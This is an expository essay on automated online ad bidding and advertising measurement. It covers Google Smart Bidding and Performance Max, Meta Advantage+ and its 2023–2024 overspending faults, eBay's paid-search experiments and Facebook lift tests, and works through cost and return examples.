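The software needs enough conversions to learn from. Google states that some of its strategies rely on a minimum number of past conversions, which varies by campaign type. When it recommends new targets, it leaves out campaigns with fewer than seven conversions because their performance is too unpredictable, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies*. Some such cut-off makes sense because small counts vary widely by chance. A campaign with a true cost per conversion of $50 would average seven conversions for every $350 spent. If conversions arrive independently, the count will be below four or above ten nearly one time in five. The measured cost would then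 be above about $88 or below $35, even though the campaign had not changed.

Google reduces the problem by pooling data. If several of an advertiser's campaigns match the same search phrase, the software can learn from all of them, so a new keyword does not have to start without data. This helps an advertiser with many small campaigns more than one with few sales overall.

Conversions also have to arrive promptly. Someone who clicks on a mortgage advertisement may take a month to apply. Until then the advertiser has paid for a click with no conversion to report, so a simple feedback rule would cut the campaign's bids because it would appear too expensive. Google says its software adapts to each business's usual delay when weighing recent data against older data, but it still advises advertisers to wait one or two conversion cycles after a change before judging the results. For the mortgage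 lender, that could mean spending for two months before it can judge a new target.

Finally, the values have to match what the advertiser cares about. Under Target CPA every conversion counts the same, so a $20 pair of laces counts as much as a $200 pair of boots unless the retailer separates them. Target ROAS avoids this, but retailers often have easier access to revenue figures than to profit figures. Suppose boots and sandals both sell for $100, with a margin of $40 on the boots and $10 on the sandals, and the retailer sets a target of $4 of revenue per dollar of advertising. A sale that costs $25 in advertising earns $15 on boots and loses $15 on sandals. The software treats the two sales identically because the retailer reported a value of $100 for each. If the retailer reported margins instead, the software would bid four times as much for a likely boot buyer as for an equally likely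 sandal buyer.

Even perfect margins leave open whether the advertisement caused the sale.

### Evidence for the gains

Google says Smart Bidding delivers more conversions, or more conversion value, at a cost "comparable to or better than existing performance goals". Google also calls auction-by-auction bidding the "most precise and effective way" to set bids.

There is a good argument that software should beat manual bidding. In one of Google's examples, a mortgage lender finds that people on phones convert 20% less often than people on computers, so it cuts its phone bids by 20%. The cut fits the average but makes bids too low in the morning, when people research loans on their phones before work. Software can raise phone bids in the morning and lower them at other times. It can also adjust bids for combinations of city, browser and search phrase that no employee would have time to examine.

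There is little independent evidence of how much this is worth in sales or profit. Balseiro and colleagues compare automated methods with one another, and Feng and colleagues compare theirs with perfect foresight. Neither group compares Smart Bidding with a competent person setting bids by hand, and most of these researchers worked at Google. The loveholidays example, which Google selected, does include a comparison with another system.

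Google's wording also sets a low standard, because an advertiser can beat its existing goal and still do worse than it would with the best alternative. The retailer in the table met its $50 goal while giving up $200 of profit. A more convincing test would randomly assign similar regions to Smart Bidding or the advertiser's previous method, give both groups the same budget, and compare profit from all sales. Comparing the months before and after a switch would not be enough, because demand and competition also change.

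I think automated bidding probably helps many advertisers who have plenty of data, but I'm judging mostly from how the system works.

### The August 2026 change

On August 17, 2026, Google began changing how its software treats targets in campaigns that are short of budget. It had announced the change on June 15, and Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, quoted Google's warning that "you may need to adjust your campaigns' CPA or ROAS targets".

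Under the old system, a campaign with a tight budget often did better than its target. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign with a target of $10 and an actual cost of $5 per conversion. After the change, the same campaign would "deliver more closely to a $10 actual CPA" unless the advertiser lowered the target. Google said it would not adjust any targets itself.

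If the retailer in the thirty-conversion example has a budget of $200 and keeps its target at $50, the best use of the money is to buy the ten conversions at $20 each, for a profit of $400. The formula for a tight budget does this because it no longer includes T. The target in the mathematical problem is a maximum, but after August 2026 Google's software treats it more like a figure to hit. If the campaign delivered at exactly $50 per conversion, the $200 would buy only four conversions and the profit would be $40. Google promises only to come closer to the target, so the profit may fall by less than this.

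Google's reason is predictability. In the old system, raising the retailer's budget from $200 to $700 would have raised its average cost from $20 to $35, even though its target stayed at $50. Google says such shifts confused advertisers, and that a campaign will now perform in line with its target at any budget. This helps a company that plans to grow, but in the example the cost is steadier only because the retailer now gets less for its small budget.

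Google also says the change will not directly increase an advertiser's spending, because budgets still apply. Even so, each conversion could cost more. Google's claim also doesn't establish how its total revenue will change, since higher bids from one advertiser can raise the prices its rivals pay.

An advertiser that liked its old results had two main options. It could lower the target to match its recent performance, which a tool Google released in July made easy. The retailer would enter $20 and keep its ten conversions. If it later raised its budget to $700, it would also have to raise the target to $35, because a $20 target would rule out all the conversions that cost $50. The advertiser could instead switch to Maximize conversions, which tries to get as many conversions as possible for the budget. The old system did nearly the same for campaigns short of money, but Maximize conversions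 has no target to limit the average cost if the budget later becomes large.

The change covers Target CPA and Target ROAS in search, shopping, travel, Performance Max and Demand Gen campaigns. Demand Gen campaigns run on YouTube and other Google services. The change does not affect campaigns with ample budgets. Display and hotel campaigns already worked this way, and app campaigns are not changing. The change may also affect how campaigns that run across several Google services divide money between those services.

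*Google Issues Formal Clarification on Smart Bidding Change That Could Raise CPAs* (2026), by the marketing agency TechWyse, reports that Google issued public clarifications after advertisers worried about losing efficiency. Two days after the change began, another agency, 97th Floor, published *Google Just Changed How It Spends Your Ad Budget* (2026), which describes many advertisers as unhappy but says the change could be good for those whose targets reflected their business goals.

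Many targets were probably old or carelessly set, because an advertiser could leave such a target in place for years at no cost while a tight budget kept spending down. Google then changed how targets worked, and advertisers who missed the notice in their accounts would find out from their results.

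## What advertisers still decide in Performance Max and Advantage+

In an ordinary search campaign, an advertiser still picks the keywords and writes the ads, even if its target is outdated. In Performance Max and Advantage+, it mainly controls the goal, the target and the budget. It can provide many other inputs, but Google and Meta treat many of them as raw material or suggestions.

### What goes in and what the platform chooses

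To start a Performance Max campaign, the shoe retailer chooses the conversions it wants and sets a budget, and it can add a target cost or return. It also supplies text and images, or links its product list so Google can build advertisements from it. Google then sets the bids, finds the audience, assembles each advertisement, and divides the money among Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and its other services. Google's *About Performance Max campaigns* recommends the product to advertisers who want results "without restricting where your ads appear".

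The retailer can describe its likely customers, for example by uploading a list of past buyers. Google calls this an audience signal, and PPC Land's *Performance Max* explains that it suggests who might buy but doesn't restrict who sees the advertisement. The retailer can also enter search themes, phrases such as "waterproof hiking boots" that it expects customers to type. To keep a particular search out of Performance Max, it can run a separate search campaign with that exact phrase as a keyword, which normally takes priority. But Performance Max may still show ads on some searches for the retailer's brand if the search campaign is short of budget.

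Advertisers can turn off several kinds of automation. Google may write extra headlines, or send people to a different page of a retailer's site from the one the retailer chose, unless the retailer opts out. New automation can also apply to campaigns that are already running. In March 2026, Google added AI-generated voice-overs to existing videos unless advertisers opted out by the 20th.

Advertisers provide even less for Advantage+. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) lists an objective, a budget, a country and a set of text, images or videos. Meta decides who sees which version, where, and at what price. The main automation switches, for budget, audience and placement, are on by default, and a campaign with any of them off no longer counts as Advantage+. Meta still offers some control over placements, and *Meta offers updated ad placement control guidance* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that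 the company revised its guide to those options in October 2026.

In the table, "suggested" means that the platform may go beyond what the advertiser entered.

| Decision | Performance Max | Advantage+ |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Set by the advertiser | Set by the advertiser |
| Target | Set by the advertiser, optional | Set by the advertiser, optional |
| Budget | Total set by the advertiser; division among services set by Google | Total set by the advertiser; division among groups of advertisements set by Meta, within any limits the advertiser adds |
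| Audience | Suggested by the advertiser | Suggested by the advertiser, who can exclude lists of people |
| Placement | Set by Google; some accounts can switch off parts of the network | Set by Meta, unless the advertiser switches to manual placements |
| Search terms | Suggested by the advertiser, who can exclude words and brands | No keywords |
| Creative | Material supplied by the advertiser; combinations and some additions set by Google | Material supplied by the advertiser; version shown set by Meta |
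| Reporting | Set by Google | Set by Meta |

The advertiser can also loosen its target return to reach new customers. In June 2026 Google extended a setting for this, called ROAS tolerance, to Performance Max campaigns without a product list, as MediaPost reported in *Google Ads, Platforms See Major Bidding Changes*. The advertiser sets how far the software may lower the target. With a target of $4 per dollar spent and a tolerance of 10%, the software could lower the target to $3.60.

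Meta's earlier Advantage+ Shopping campaigns let advertisers cap the share of their budget that went to existing customers, but Meta has removed that control. The cap was useful, according to Search Engine Journal's *How To Structure A Full-Funnel Ecommerce Account For Q4*, because someone who has already visited the site three times is much cheaper to convert than a stranger, so software with a single cost target spends on that person first. Advertisers can rebuild the cap with one group of advertisements for existing customers, another that excludes them, and a spending limit on each. Search Engine Journal reports that most had not done so by October 2026 because their campaigns kept running and the reported return still looked fine.

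### AI Max for Search

Google now offers much of this automation in ordinary search campaigns. A setting called AI Max for Search lets Google show an advertisement on searches beyond the advertiser's keywords, rewrite its text and choose the page it leads to. In a 2026 presentation for advertisers, Google describes AI Max as the default for new campaigns. Google also plans to retire Dynamic Search Ads, an older product that matches searches to pages on an advertiser's site, in February 2027.

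With AI Max on, the retailer can still block individual words and brands, and list the pages that Google may or may not use. It can also restrict the text Google writes by setting up to 25 banned terms and 40 instructions per campaign, such as a rule against naming competitors. Google is testing a feature called AI Brief with a small group. It lets advertisers describe in their own words the searches, audiences and messages they want. This would give them more say in the campaign, but they would still need to check how closely Google followed their instructions.

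### Controls that Google removed and restored

Google began loosening keyword controls before Performance Max existed. An exact-match keyword once matched only searches for those exact words. Google gradually extended it to misspellings, plurals and different word orders, and in 2018 to other searches it judged to have the same meaning. In 2021 Google retired the broad match modifier, a plus sign advertisers put before a word to require it in the search.

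Performance Max went on general release in November 2021 with "very few levers to actually influence performance", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Performance Max*. For three years Google reported little beyond a campaign's overall results, so retailers could not see how their spending was split between YouTube and Search. Many retailers did not choose the product, because Google automatically converted their Smart Shopping campaigns to Performance Max between July and September 2022 and then stopped offering Smart Shopping. They could still use Standard Shopping, a manual alternative, but PPC Land reports that Google did not treat it equally with Performance Max in the auction until October 2024.

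The controls came back slowly. PPC Land dates the main steps as follows:

- **November 2023:** search themes reached Google's interface for outside software, with a limit of 25 per group of advertising material. Google doubled the limit in May 2025.
- **March 2025:** Google raised the limit on negative keywords, words that block an advertisement from matching searches, to 10,000 per account. During 2025 it also finished introducing negative keywords for individual campaigns.
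- **April 30, 2025:** Google announced reports on channels and search terms. It extended channel reports to all campaigns that November.
- **July 2026:** some accounts could switch off display advertising and search partners, which are outside sites that carry Google's search advertisements.

In *Unlock more visibility and control in Performance Max*, Google credits advertisers' feedback for the 2025 improvements. But the channel figures it opened to outside software in January 2026 went back only to June 1, 2025, so advertisers can't use them to check the product's first three and a half years.

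Most of these changes let advertisers inspect or block things. The retailer may now learn that 40% of its budget went to YouTube, but it cannot tell Google to spend 20% there instead.

### Whether more control means worse results

In February 2024, Google defended the lack of channel reports in Performance Max. It argued that channel figures would mislead advertisers, because the system optimizes the return on the next dollar across all of Google's services rather than choosing the service with the highest average return.

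The argument is sound but limited. Suppose the retailer's sales cost $20 on average through Search and $45 through YouTube, but one more sale would cost $50 through either. Moving money from YouTube to Search would then reduce the number of sales, despite Search's lower average, because each sale gained on Search would cost $50 or more and each sale lost on YouTube would have cost $50 or less.

A restriction cannot improve the best possible result on a fixed goal, because unrestricted software could make the same purchases. It can still help if the software predicts poorly or the goal isn't what the advertiser wants. For example, a retailer that asks for sales but wants new customers may do better with a restriction, even if it makes fewer sales.

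The platforms' figures don't show how much a given control affects results. Google claims that advertisers who adopt AI Max or Performance Max get an average of 15% more conversions, or conversion value, on Search at a similar cost or return. The footnote limits this to two weeks in early 2026 and to advertisers outside retail who got at least 30% of their conversions or value on Search text ads from these products. Advertisers who got poor results probably used the products less, and many would have fallen below that threshold. The figure also doesn't compare Performance Max with and without a given control.

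In 2024, Meta's Susan Li cited a study that found a 22% higher return on advertising spending for American advertisers using Advantage+ Shopping. In Marketing Brew's *How media buyers are navigating higher ad prices on Meta*, Meta cites a newer internal analysis of more than a million campaigns that found average revenue of $4.13 per advertising dollar, up 25% since 2022. That figure covers spending on Meta in general, so it is weak evidence about automation. The article gives a run rate of over $75 billion for Advantage+ in the second quarter of 2026, which includes advertisers who left the default on.

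In Marketing Brew's *‘It can crush our business’* (2024), agency executive Harry Delmege said Meta's tools suddenly shifted a fashion brand's ads from younger people on Instagram to people over 65 on Facebook. He put the client's loss in the high five figures and never learned whether the shift was a fault or intentional. He then began restricting some campaigns by hand and said they performed better. This is one buyer's account, without a controlled comparison.

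Haus, a firm that measures the effects of advertising, tested what happened when advertisers stopped Performance Max from showing ads on searches for their own brand names. PPC Land reports that the cost of acquiring a customer fell in every experiment, by an average of 40%. Measured by incremental revenue, however, the exclusion made results worse half the time. Whether the exclusion helped therefore depended on which result the advertiser cared about, a choice that a campaign with one goal leaves to the advertiser.

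An Intelligency Group study found that the return on search partners was 37% lower than on Google Search. This is an average, so Google can reply that the last dollar spent on search partners may still have been worthwhile. PPC Land calls that reply "internally consistent and untestable from inside an advertiser account". In 2026, Google began letting some accounts turn search partners off, which could make a randomized regional test easier.

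### How firm the budget is

The audience is only a suggestion and the target can be missed, but Google treats the budget as a firm limit over a month, though not over a day. Google's *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget* describes the daily budget as an amount the advertiser is "roughly comfortable" spending on average. Most campaigns can spend up to twice that amount on a busy day and up to 30.4 times that amount in a month, based on the average number of days in a month. A daily budget of $100 therefore allows up to $200 on one day and $3,040 in a month. Google introduced the double-spending rule in October 2017 without an opt-out, and Search Engine Land reported that it was "not going over well".

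If Google's software exceeds an advertiser's spending limit, Google pays the excess. In an example from Google's *About spending limits*, a campaign with a daily limit of $20 receives $23 worth of clicks, and the advertiser pays only $20. Some campaign types have no daily limit, but for most of them the largest possible bill is predictable.

The amount an advertiser spends is less predictable, as a change in June 2026 showed. Many advertisers run campaigns only on certain days of the week. Before the change, if a campaign had a $100 daily budget and ran on 20 days of the month, Google aimed to spend $2,000. Since June 1, it has aimed to spend $3,040 over the same 20 days, an increase of 52%. That was already the monthly limit, but advertisers who had planned to spend $2,000 now had to reduce their daily budget to about $66 to stay at that amount. Google told advertisers that no action was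 required unless the change affected their spending goals. It had first announced the change for March, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Updates Budget Pacing For Ad Scheduling* (2026).

Meta limits spending by the week as well as by the day. Its software could previously spend up to 25% over the daily budget on a good day. Jon Loomer Digital's *Increased Budget Flexibility* quotes the notice that raised this to 75%, with a weekly limit of seven times the daily budget. Advertisers can loosen these limits further by letting groups of advertisements share up to 20% of their budgets. In the example in Meta's *Ad Set Budget Sharing* (2025), a group with a $10 daily budget could then spend up to $21 in a day and $84 in a week.

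A firm budget also protects an advertiser only if it is close to what the advertiser means to spend. Google encourages "demand-led budgets", which are high enough that the campaign uses less than 90% of them, and compares a tight budget to closing a shop early. This makes sense if every extra sale is profitable. But only the target then holds spending down, and the budget matters only if the target fails. Many Meta advertisers had a similar setup when their targets failed in 2023.

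### Meta's overspending faults

On Sunday, April 23, 2023, Meta's software began spending advertisers' money far faster than usual. Many of them had relied on a cost cap, a limit on what they would pay for a result. A tight cap let an advertiser set a very high daily budget that it expected to reach only if it made many profitable sales. AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta's Overspending Glitch* reports that the caps stopped working and that the fault involved a feature called web-to-app optimization. One advertiser with a $50,000 daily budget usually spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday. By 9 a.m. that day, its account had spent $60,000, with almost no sales or site traffic.

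MediaPost reported in *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds* that the fault did not affect campaigns with cost caps, which conflicts with AdExchanger's interviews. MediaPost also cited data from the analytics firm Varos on 3,000 advertisers, 36% of whom saw the price of impressions at least double. AdExchanger first estimated the total overspending at tens of millions of dollars and later thought hundreds of millions likely, but these estimates come from outside Meta.

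Meta told Gizmodo, for *Facebook’s Ad System Went Nuts and Ripped Off Customers*, that it had no evidence of spending more than 25% over daily budgets, the margin it allowed itself. That may well be true, but the budgets still gave advertisers little protection. AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error* describes a clothing maker who usually spent $50 to $150 on a Sunday and had set a budget of $10,000 in case of an exceptional day. Meta's software spent $12,500, the maximum allowed and more than 80 times her usual amount. She said the traffic would have been a below-average return on $100.

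Advertisers mostly found out by checking their accounts or hearing from others. Two weeks later Meta had still not alerted the affected accounts, although it had earlier notified every account to promote the web-to-app feature. To claim a refund, an advertiser had to document weeks of normal spending and show that the disputed money had produced nothing. Meta rejected the clothing maker's first request, and she borrowed to cover the shortfall. Meta's representatives told six agency executives to expect half to two-thirds of the day's spending back, probably as ad credit.

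Meta began issuing refunds on May 12. Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch* cites Bloomberg's finding that the amounts were inconsistent and that many smaller advertisers waited longer. Meta apologized for "any inconvenience" and blamed a technical issue in its automated systems.

A similar fault hit Advantage+ Shopping on February 14, 2024. RC Williams, who co-founded a marketing agency, told The Verge (*Meta's 'set it and forget it' AI ad tools are misfiring*, 2024) that the software spent about 75% of two clients' daily budgets within a couple of hours. A thousand impressions cost about $250 instead of the usual $28 or less, and the advertisements brought in almost no revenue. The software stayed within the budgets, so a budget alarm would not have caught the problem. Williams needed several attempts to reach someone at Meta, who acknowledged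 a fault but did not explain it. The refund came almost a month later. He said the software kept overspending and exceeding cost caps for weeks.

Other advertisers reported losses later that year. Ashvin Melwani, co-founder of a supplement brand, told Marketing Brew that spending on three campaigns nearly quadrupled late one day in March, putting him $9,200 over budget. Meta's 25% allowance would cover the excess only if the three daily budgets totaled at least $36,800. David Herrmann, a freelance buyer, estimated that a fault in June cost his clients $300,000 to $400,000, a figure Marketing Brew could not verify. Meta replied that its system was working as expected for the vast majority of advertisers and that disruptions had become less frequent.

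Williams's agency stopped using Advantage+ in April 2024 but kept buying advertisements from Meta. It went back to setting up campaigns by hand, which took perhaps 10 to 20 minutes longer. Herrmann said that Meta can get away with the faults "because we always come back", and that his clients have nowhere else to spend as much as they do.

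## eBay switches off its search advertising

In 2012 eBay was bidding on millions of search keywords, and many people clicked on its advertisements and then bought something. It had no obvious sign of a problem, unlike the advertisers affected by Meta's faults, who were spending money and making almost no sales. Economists at eBay's research lab turned off some of the advertising to see which sales would disappear, and very few did. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes two kinds of test, one on searches for eBay's own name and one on other searches.

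### Searches for eBay's own name

Someone who typed "eBay shoes" into a search engine probably wanted to go to eBay. The results page showed an eBay advertisement at the top and an ordinary link to eBay below it. eBay paid only for clicks on the advertisement.

In the spring of 2012, eBay stopped buying these advertisements on Microsoft's search engine but kept buying them on Google. Daily clicks from Microsoft's search engine to eBay fell by 5.6%, but most of the fall was seasonal. After adjusting for traffic from Google and Yahoo over the same period, the loss was about 0.5%, according to the paper's *Supplement to “Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness”*. The standard error of that estimate is 1.8 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from a 4% loss to a 3% gain.

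eBay ran a better-controlled version in Germany in January 2013, when it stopped advertising on its own name in eight of the 16 states, chosen at random. It found no measurable effect on sales, although with so few states the test could have missed a change of 2%.

### Other keywords, region by region

An advertisement is more useful to someone who searches for "used guitar" and may not have thought of eBay. To test advertising on such keywords, Blake and colleagues used the 210 market areas into which advertisers divide the United States. They picked 133 areas at random, split them into groups of 68 and 65 whose past sales had moved together, and flipped a coin to decide which group would lose its advertisements. The group of 68 lost them, and the other 142 areas kept them.

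Over the test, advertising raised sales by an estimated 0.66%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4% to 1.7%, so the effect could have been zero. The choice of areas was not purely random because the researchers had discarded some unsuitable splits. A check that relied only on the random choice of the 133 candidate areas gave a smaller effect, about 0.2%, with twice the uncertainty.

Even a small percentage of eBay's revenue can be a lot of money, so the researchers also compared the extra revenue with its cost. Their figures imply that eBay's revenue was about 56 times its spending on the advertisements, so an extra 0.66% of revenue is worth about 37 cents for each dollar spent, a return of −63%. Even at the top of the confidence interval, each dollar brought in only 97 cents. The experiment therefore showed, by a narrow margin, that the advertisements cost more than they earned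 during the test, although it could not show that they had any effect.

The effect varied by type of customer. New and infrequent buyers bought more when they saw the advertisements. Frequent buyers did not, but their clicks accounted for most of the cost. The effect did not vary by type of product. The researchers expected that advertisements might help where people didn't know eBay sold the item, but across 378 categories they found no more significant effects than chance would produce.

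The true return may have been better than −63%, because the experiment measured only short-term sales and a new customer can keep buying for years. But eBay would have gained more by advertising to new customers but not to frequent ones. The cap that Meta removed from Advantage+ Shopping gave advertisers some control over how their spending was divided between new and existing customers.

### Why the usual estimates were so high

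Without an experiment, eBay could have estimated its return by using ordinary regression to check whether sales were higher at the times and places where it spent more on advertising. Blake and colleagues ran this regression for comparison and got a very different estimate from the experimental one.

| Method | Revenue per dollar of advertising | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Regression without controls | More than $42 | More than 4,100% |
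| Regression with controls for region and date | More than $17 | More than 1,600% |
| Experiment, from the percentage change in sales | 37 cents | −63% |
| Experiment, from the change in dollars | 20 cents | −80% |

The regressions overstate the effect of the advertisements because eBay paid by the click, so its spending rose whenever more people went shopping. In December people search for presents, click on more advertisements and buy more. eBay's advertising spending and sales therefore rise together even if the advertisements have no effect. Controls for date and region account for Christmas and the size of Chicago, but not for a cold week in Chicago that sends people looking for coats.

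Attribution has the same flaw at the level of the individual. Someone who has decided to buy is more likely to search, click and buy, so the people who click would have bought more than other people even without the advertisement. Economists call this a selection problem. Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms’ Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, give an idea of its size on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. When no rival is advertising, a brand's advertisement on searches for its own name raises the chance that a searcher clicks through to the brand by 1.4 percentage points, compared with a naive estimate of 40 points.

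Software that bids for attributed sales will target these people. Suppose one person searches for the shoe retailer's name and has a 20% chance of buying after clicking the advertisement and a 19% chance without it. Another searches for "hiking boots" and has chances of 4% and 1%. The advertisement raises the first person's chance of buying by one percentage point and the second person's by three. But under the Target CPA formula, with the earlier multiplier of $80, the software bids $16 for a click from the first person and $3.20 for a click from the second. Bids based only on the increase would be 80 cents and $2.40.

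More accurate predictions don't fix this, because the software predicts who will buy rather than whom the advertisement will persuade. A low price for the first person's click doesn't fix it either, because a cheap attributed sale leaves the software more room to spend on expensive ones elsewhere.

### Why large experiments give wide ranges

An advertiser could respond by running experiments, as eBay did, but the results are often too imprecise to use. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) studied 25 experiments by large American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, a campaign with a measured return of 20% could have done anything from losing 30% to gaining 70%.

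The trouble is that purchases are erratic. Most people buy nothing from a given shop in a given fortnight, and a few spend hundreds of dollars. A working paper version, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), works through a typical retail campaign:

1. The campaign costs 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, it needs 17.5 cents of extra profit per person, or 35 cents of extra sales.
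2. Average sales are $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75.
3. With a million people who see the advertisement and a million who don't, the standard error of the difference is $75 × √(2/1,000,000), or 10.6 cents.
4. If the measured effect is the true 35 cents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 to 56 cents of sales.

After subtracting the cost, that interval covers returns from −49% to 99%. The retailer has tested two million people and learned that the campaign had an effect, but not whether it made money. The margin of error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the sample size, so narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 110 million people. With 200,000 people, the retailer would usually fail to detect any effect.

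Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. To distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, the median retail experiment would have to be 61 times larger. The median experiment for the financial firms, which were counting new accounts, would have to be 1,241 times larger.

This does not justify going back to regressions or attribution. If the people who saw the advertisement in the example were customers who spend 5% more anyway, that alone would produce a difference of 35 cents. A comparison without random assignment would need to remove such differences almost perfectly.

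eBay learned as much as it did partly because the result was so bad. Its main estimate had a margin of about 60 percentage points on either side, so a similar test of a campaign that returned 10% would not have shown whether it made or lost money.

Lewis and Rao warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. A new company has few existing customers, so sales caused by advertising stand out more. But a small company also has fewer sales to count. If a shop would normally make about 100 sales in each half of its territory during a test, and sales arrive independently, the halves would have to differ by about 28 sales before chance became an unlikely explanation.

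### When rivals bid on the name

eBay is very well known, and when it ran the test no rival was competing for the top of the page on searches for its name. Simonov, Nosko and Rao (2018), in *Competition and Crowd-Out for Brand Keywords*, conclude from experiments on Bing that this combination "is not the norm". Without rivals, they find results like eBay's: advertising on its own name brought a brand 1% to 4% more traffic, and less for the larger brands. With rivals, the advertisement also keeps someone else out of the top position.

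Bing shuffles the advertisements on a small share of its searches, so researchers can measure how many clicks rivals take from a brand. In *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search*, Simonov and Hill (2021) find that rivals get 6% to 15% of the clicks when the brand's advertisement is not in the top paid position, about ten times as many as when it is. Some of those clicks are worth little, and many were probably mistakes. In a 2018 draft, Simonov and Hill report that about 43% of people who clicked on a rival's advertisement in the top position went back to Bing within 30 seconds, compared with about 6% for the brand's own links.

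The brand also pays more for this protection than its reports show. The average price in the draft is 23 cents a click, but most of those clicks would have come through the free link anyway. Each click that the brand would not otherwise have received cost between 60 cents and $1.03, depending on how many rivals were advertising. If every company stopped bidding on the others' names, they could all save this money, but any one of them would gain by starting again.

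A test at Edmunds.com, a car information site, had a very different result from eBay's. In 2015 Edmunds stopped advertising on its own name in 105 of the 210 American market areas. More than half of the traffic from those advertisements disappeared, according to VoxEU's *An experiment to estimate the effectiveness of branded search ads*. The loss was 72% in areas that had relied heavily on the advertisements. The researchers think the missing visitors probably went to rivals bidding on "Edmunds", though they did not observe this.

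The Edmunds and eBay figures aren't directly comparable, because the Edmunds figure is a share of paid traffic and eBay's 0.5% is a share of all clicks from one search engine. But eBay could have lost half of its paid clicks too only if they made up about 1% of the total, which is hard to believe. A more serious limit is that Edmunds measured visits rather than sales, and the Bing results suggest that the visitors a rival takes may not be the most valuable ones.

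Edmunds was smaller than eBay but not a small business, with 700 employees and more than $200 million in annual revenue. Goette, Coviello and Gneezy call it "arguably a more representative company" in *A Large-Scale Field Experiment to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising*. Another experiment, described in *The Effects of Search Advertising on Competitors*, had a similar result and measured something closer to sales. A company that cut its search advertising in some markets had about 23% fewer customer registrations there. Whether the advertising was worth its price depends on how much the company earns from each registration.

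So eBay's result is a poor guide to whether another company's search advertising works. The selection problem applies much more widely, since people who search for a company by name are likely buyers whether or not a rival is bidding. Haus got mixed results when it kept Performance Max off searches for advertisers' own names, perhaps partly because some advertisers had more rivals than others.

### How companies reacted

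eBay went back to advertising on its own name after the 2012 test, then stopped in 2013. The business press covered the findings that March, and any company could have copied the test on its own name by pausing a few keywords. Rao and Simonov used Bing's records to see what about a thousand companies did. Among those without regular rivals on their own name, about 11% stopped advertising on it. They found no increase in the sudden stops and starts that would suggest companies were running tests.

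Of 395 companies that faced little competition, 72% had at some point changed their advertising sharply enough that they could have estimated its effect. The size of that effect did not predict whether they advertised later. Rao and Simonov suggest that internal incentives are one reason. A marketing manager who runs a test may discover that past spending was wasted and lose part of the budget, while the savings go to the company. A chief financial officer has more reason to want the answer, but doesn't usually run the campaigns.

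Two large companies have described cuts on a similar scale or larger, though these are company accounts rather than experiments. Procter & Gamble, the maker of Tide and Pampers, said in July 2017 that it had cut more than $100 million of digital advertising in one quarter without hurting its sales growth. But its sales that quarter were about $16 billion. If the cut had lost it $200 million in sales, that would have been little more than 1% of the total, and the company had no comparison group to reveal the loss.

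Kevin Frisch, Uber's former head of performance marketing, has said that the company cut about $100 million from a $150 million annual budget for getting people to install its app, and that installations barely changed. Many installations that Uber had credited to advertising began to show up as unpaid. Frisch attributed much of this to fraud, in which advertising firms claimed credit for installations they had nothing to do with. At eBay, where the result looked similar, the clicks came from real customers, so removing fake traffic would not have corrected the figures.

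## Randomized tests on Facebook and the results platforms report

Neither Procter & Gamble nor Uber had a comparison group when it cut its advertising. A platform can build one into the auction because it controls which advertisements each person sees and can withhold an advertisement from some people. Facebook began offering these tests, known in the trade as lift tests, to large advertisers in 2015 and doesn't charge for them.

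### How a lift test works

Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, describe Facebook's procedure:

1. The advertiser picks a target audience and decides what share of it to use as a control group. Facebook assigns people to the test group or the control group at random. Because people log in, they stay in the same group on their phones and their computers.
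2. Facebook enters the advertisement in auctions for both groups.
3. If the advertisement wins an auction for someone in the test group, that person can see it. If it wins for someone in the control group, Facebook withholds it at the last moment and shows the runner-up, which is what the person would have seen without the campaign.
4. Code on the advertiser's site reports purchases from both groups, whether or not anyone clicked.

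Facebook's software learns during a campaign to direct the advertisement towards likely buyers. It does this equally in both randomized groups, so the comparison stays fair.

Suppose the shoe retailer spends $50,000 on a campaign, and the platform attributes 1,000 purchases to it, or $50 each. The retailer also runs the campaign as a lift test with two equal groups, and everyone in the test group sees the advertisement. The test group makes 3,000 purchases and the control group makes 2,700, so the campaign causes 300 purchases, at about $167 each. Lift is the increase as a percentage of the purchases that would have happened anyway, in this case 300 divided by 2,700, or 11%. If each sale is worth $60 to the retailer, the campaign makes $10,000 according to the platform's report but loses $32,000 according to the test.

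The 300 extra sales are an estimate. If purchases are independent of one another, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 150 to 450, which puts the cost of each extra sale between about $110 and $330. Even the low end is more than twice the reported $50.

Many people in the test group never see the advertisement, because they don't visit Facebook that week or a rival outbids the advertiser. One retailer in the 2018 paper tested a campaign on 25.5 million people. In the test group 0.045% made a purchase, against 0.033% in the control group. Only 37% of the test group had seen the advertisement, so Gordon and colleagues divided the difference by 0.37 to get the effect on those who had, about 0.033 percentage points. Since 0.079% of those people bought something, about 0.046% would have bought something without seeing it. The lift among people who saw the advertisement was 73%, with a confidence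 interval from 49% to 103%.

### Statistical corrections without a control group

Most campaigns run without a control group, but an analyst can still compare people who saw the advertisement with people in the same audience who did not. For the retailer above, that comparison gives a lift of 316%, more than four times the true figure.

Part of the error arises because the software shows the advertisement to people who are likely to buy. People who spend a lot of time online also see more advertisements and buy more online, and rivals' bids affect who sees the advertisement. Analysts try to correct for these effects by matching. A model estimates each person's chance of seeing the advertisement, and the analyst compares people with similar chances who did and did not see it.

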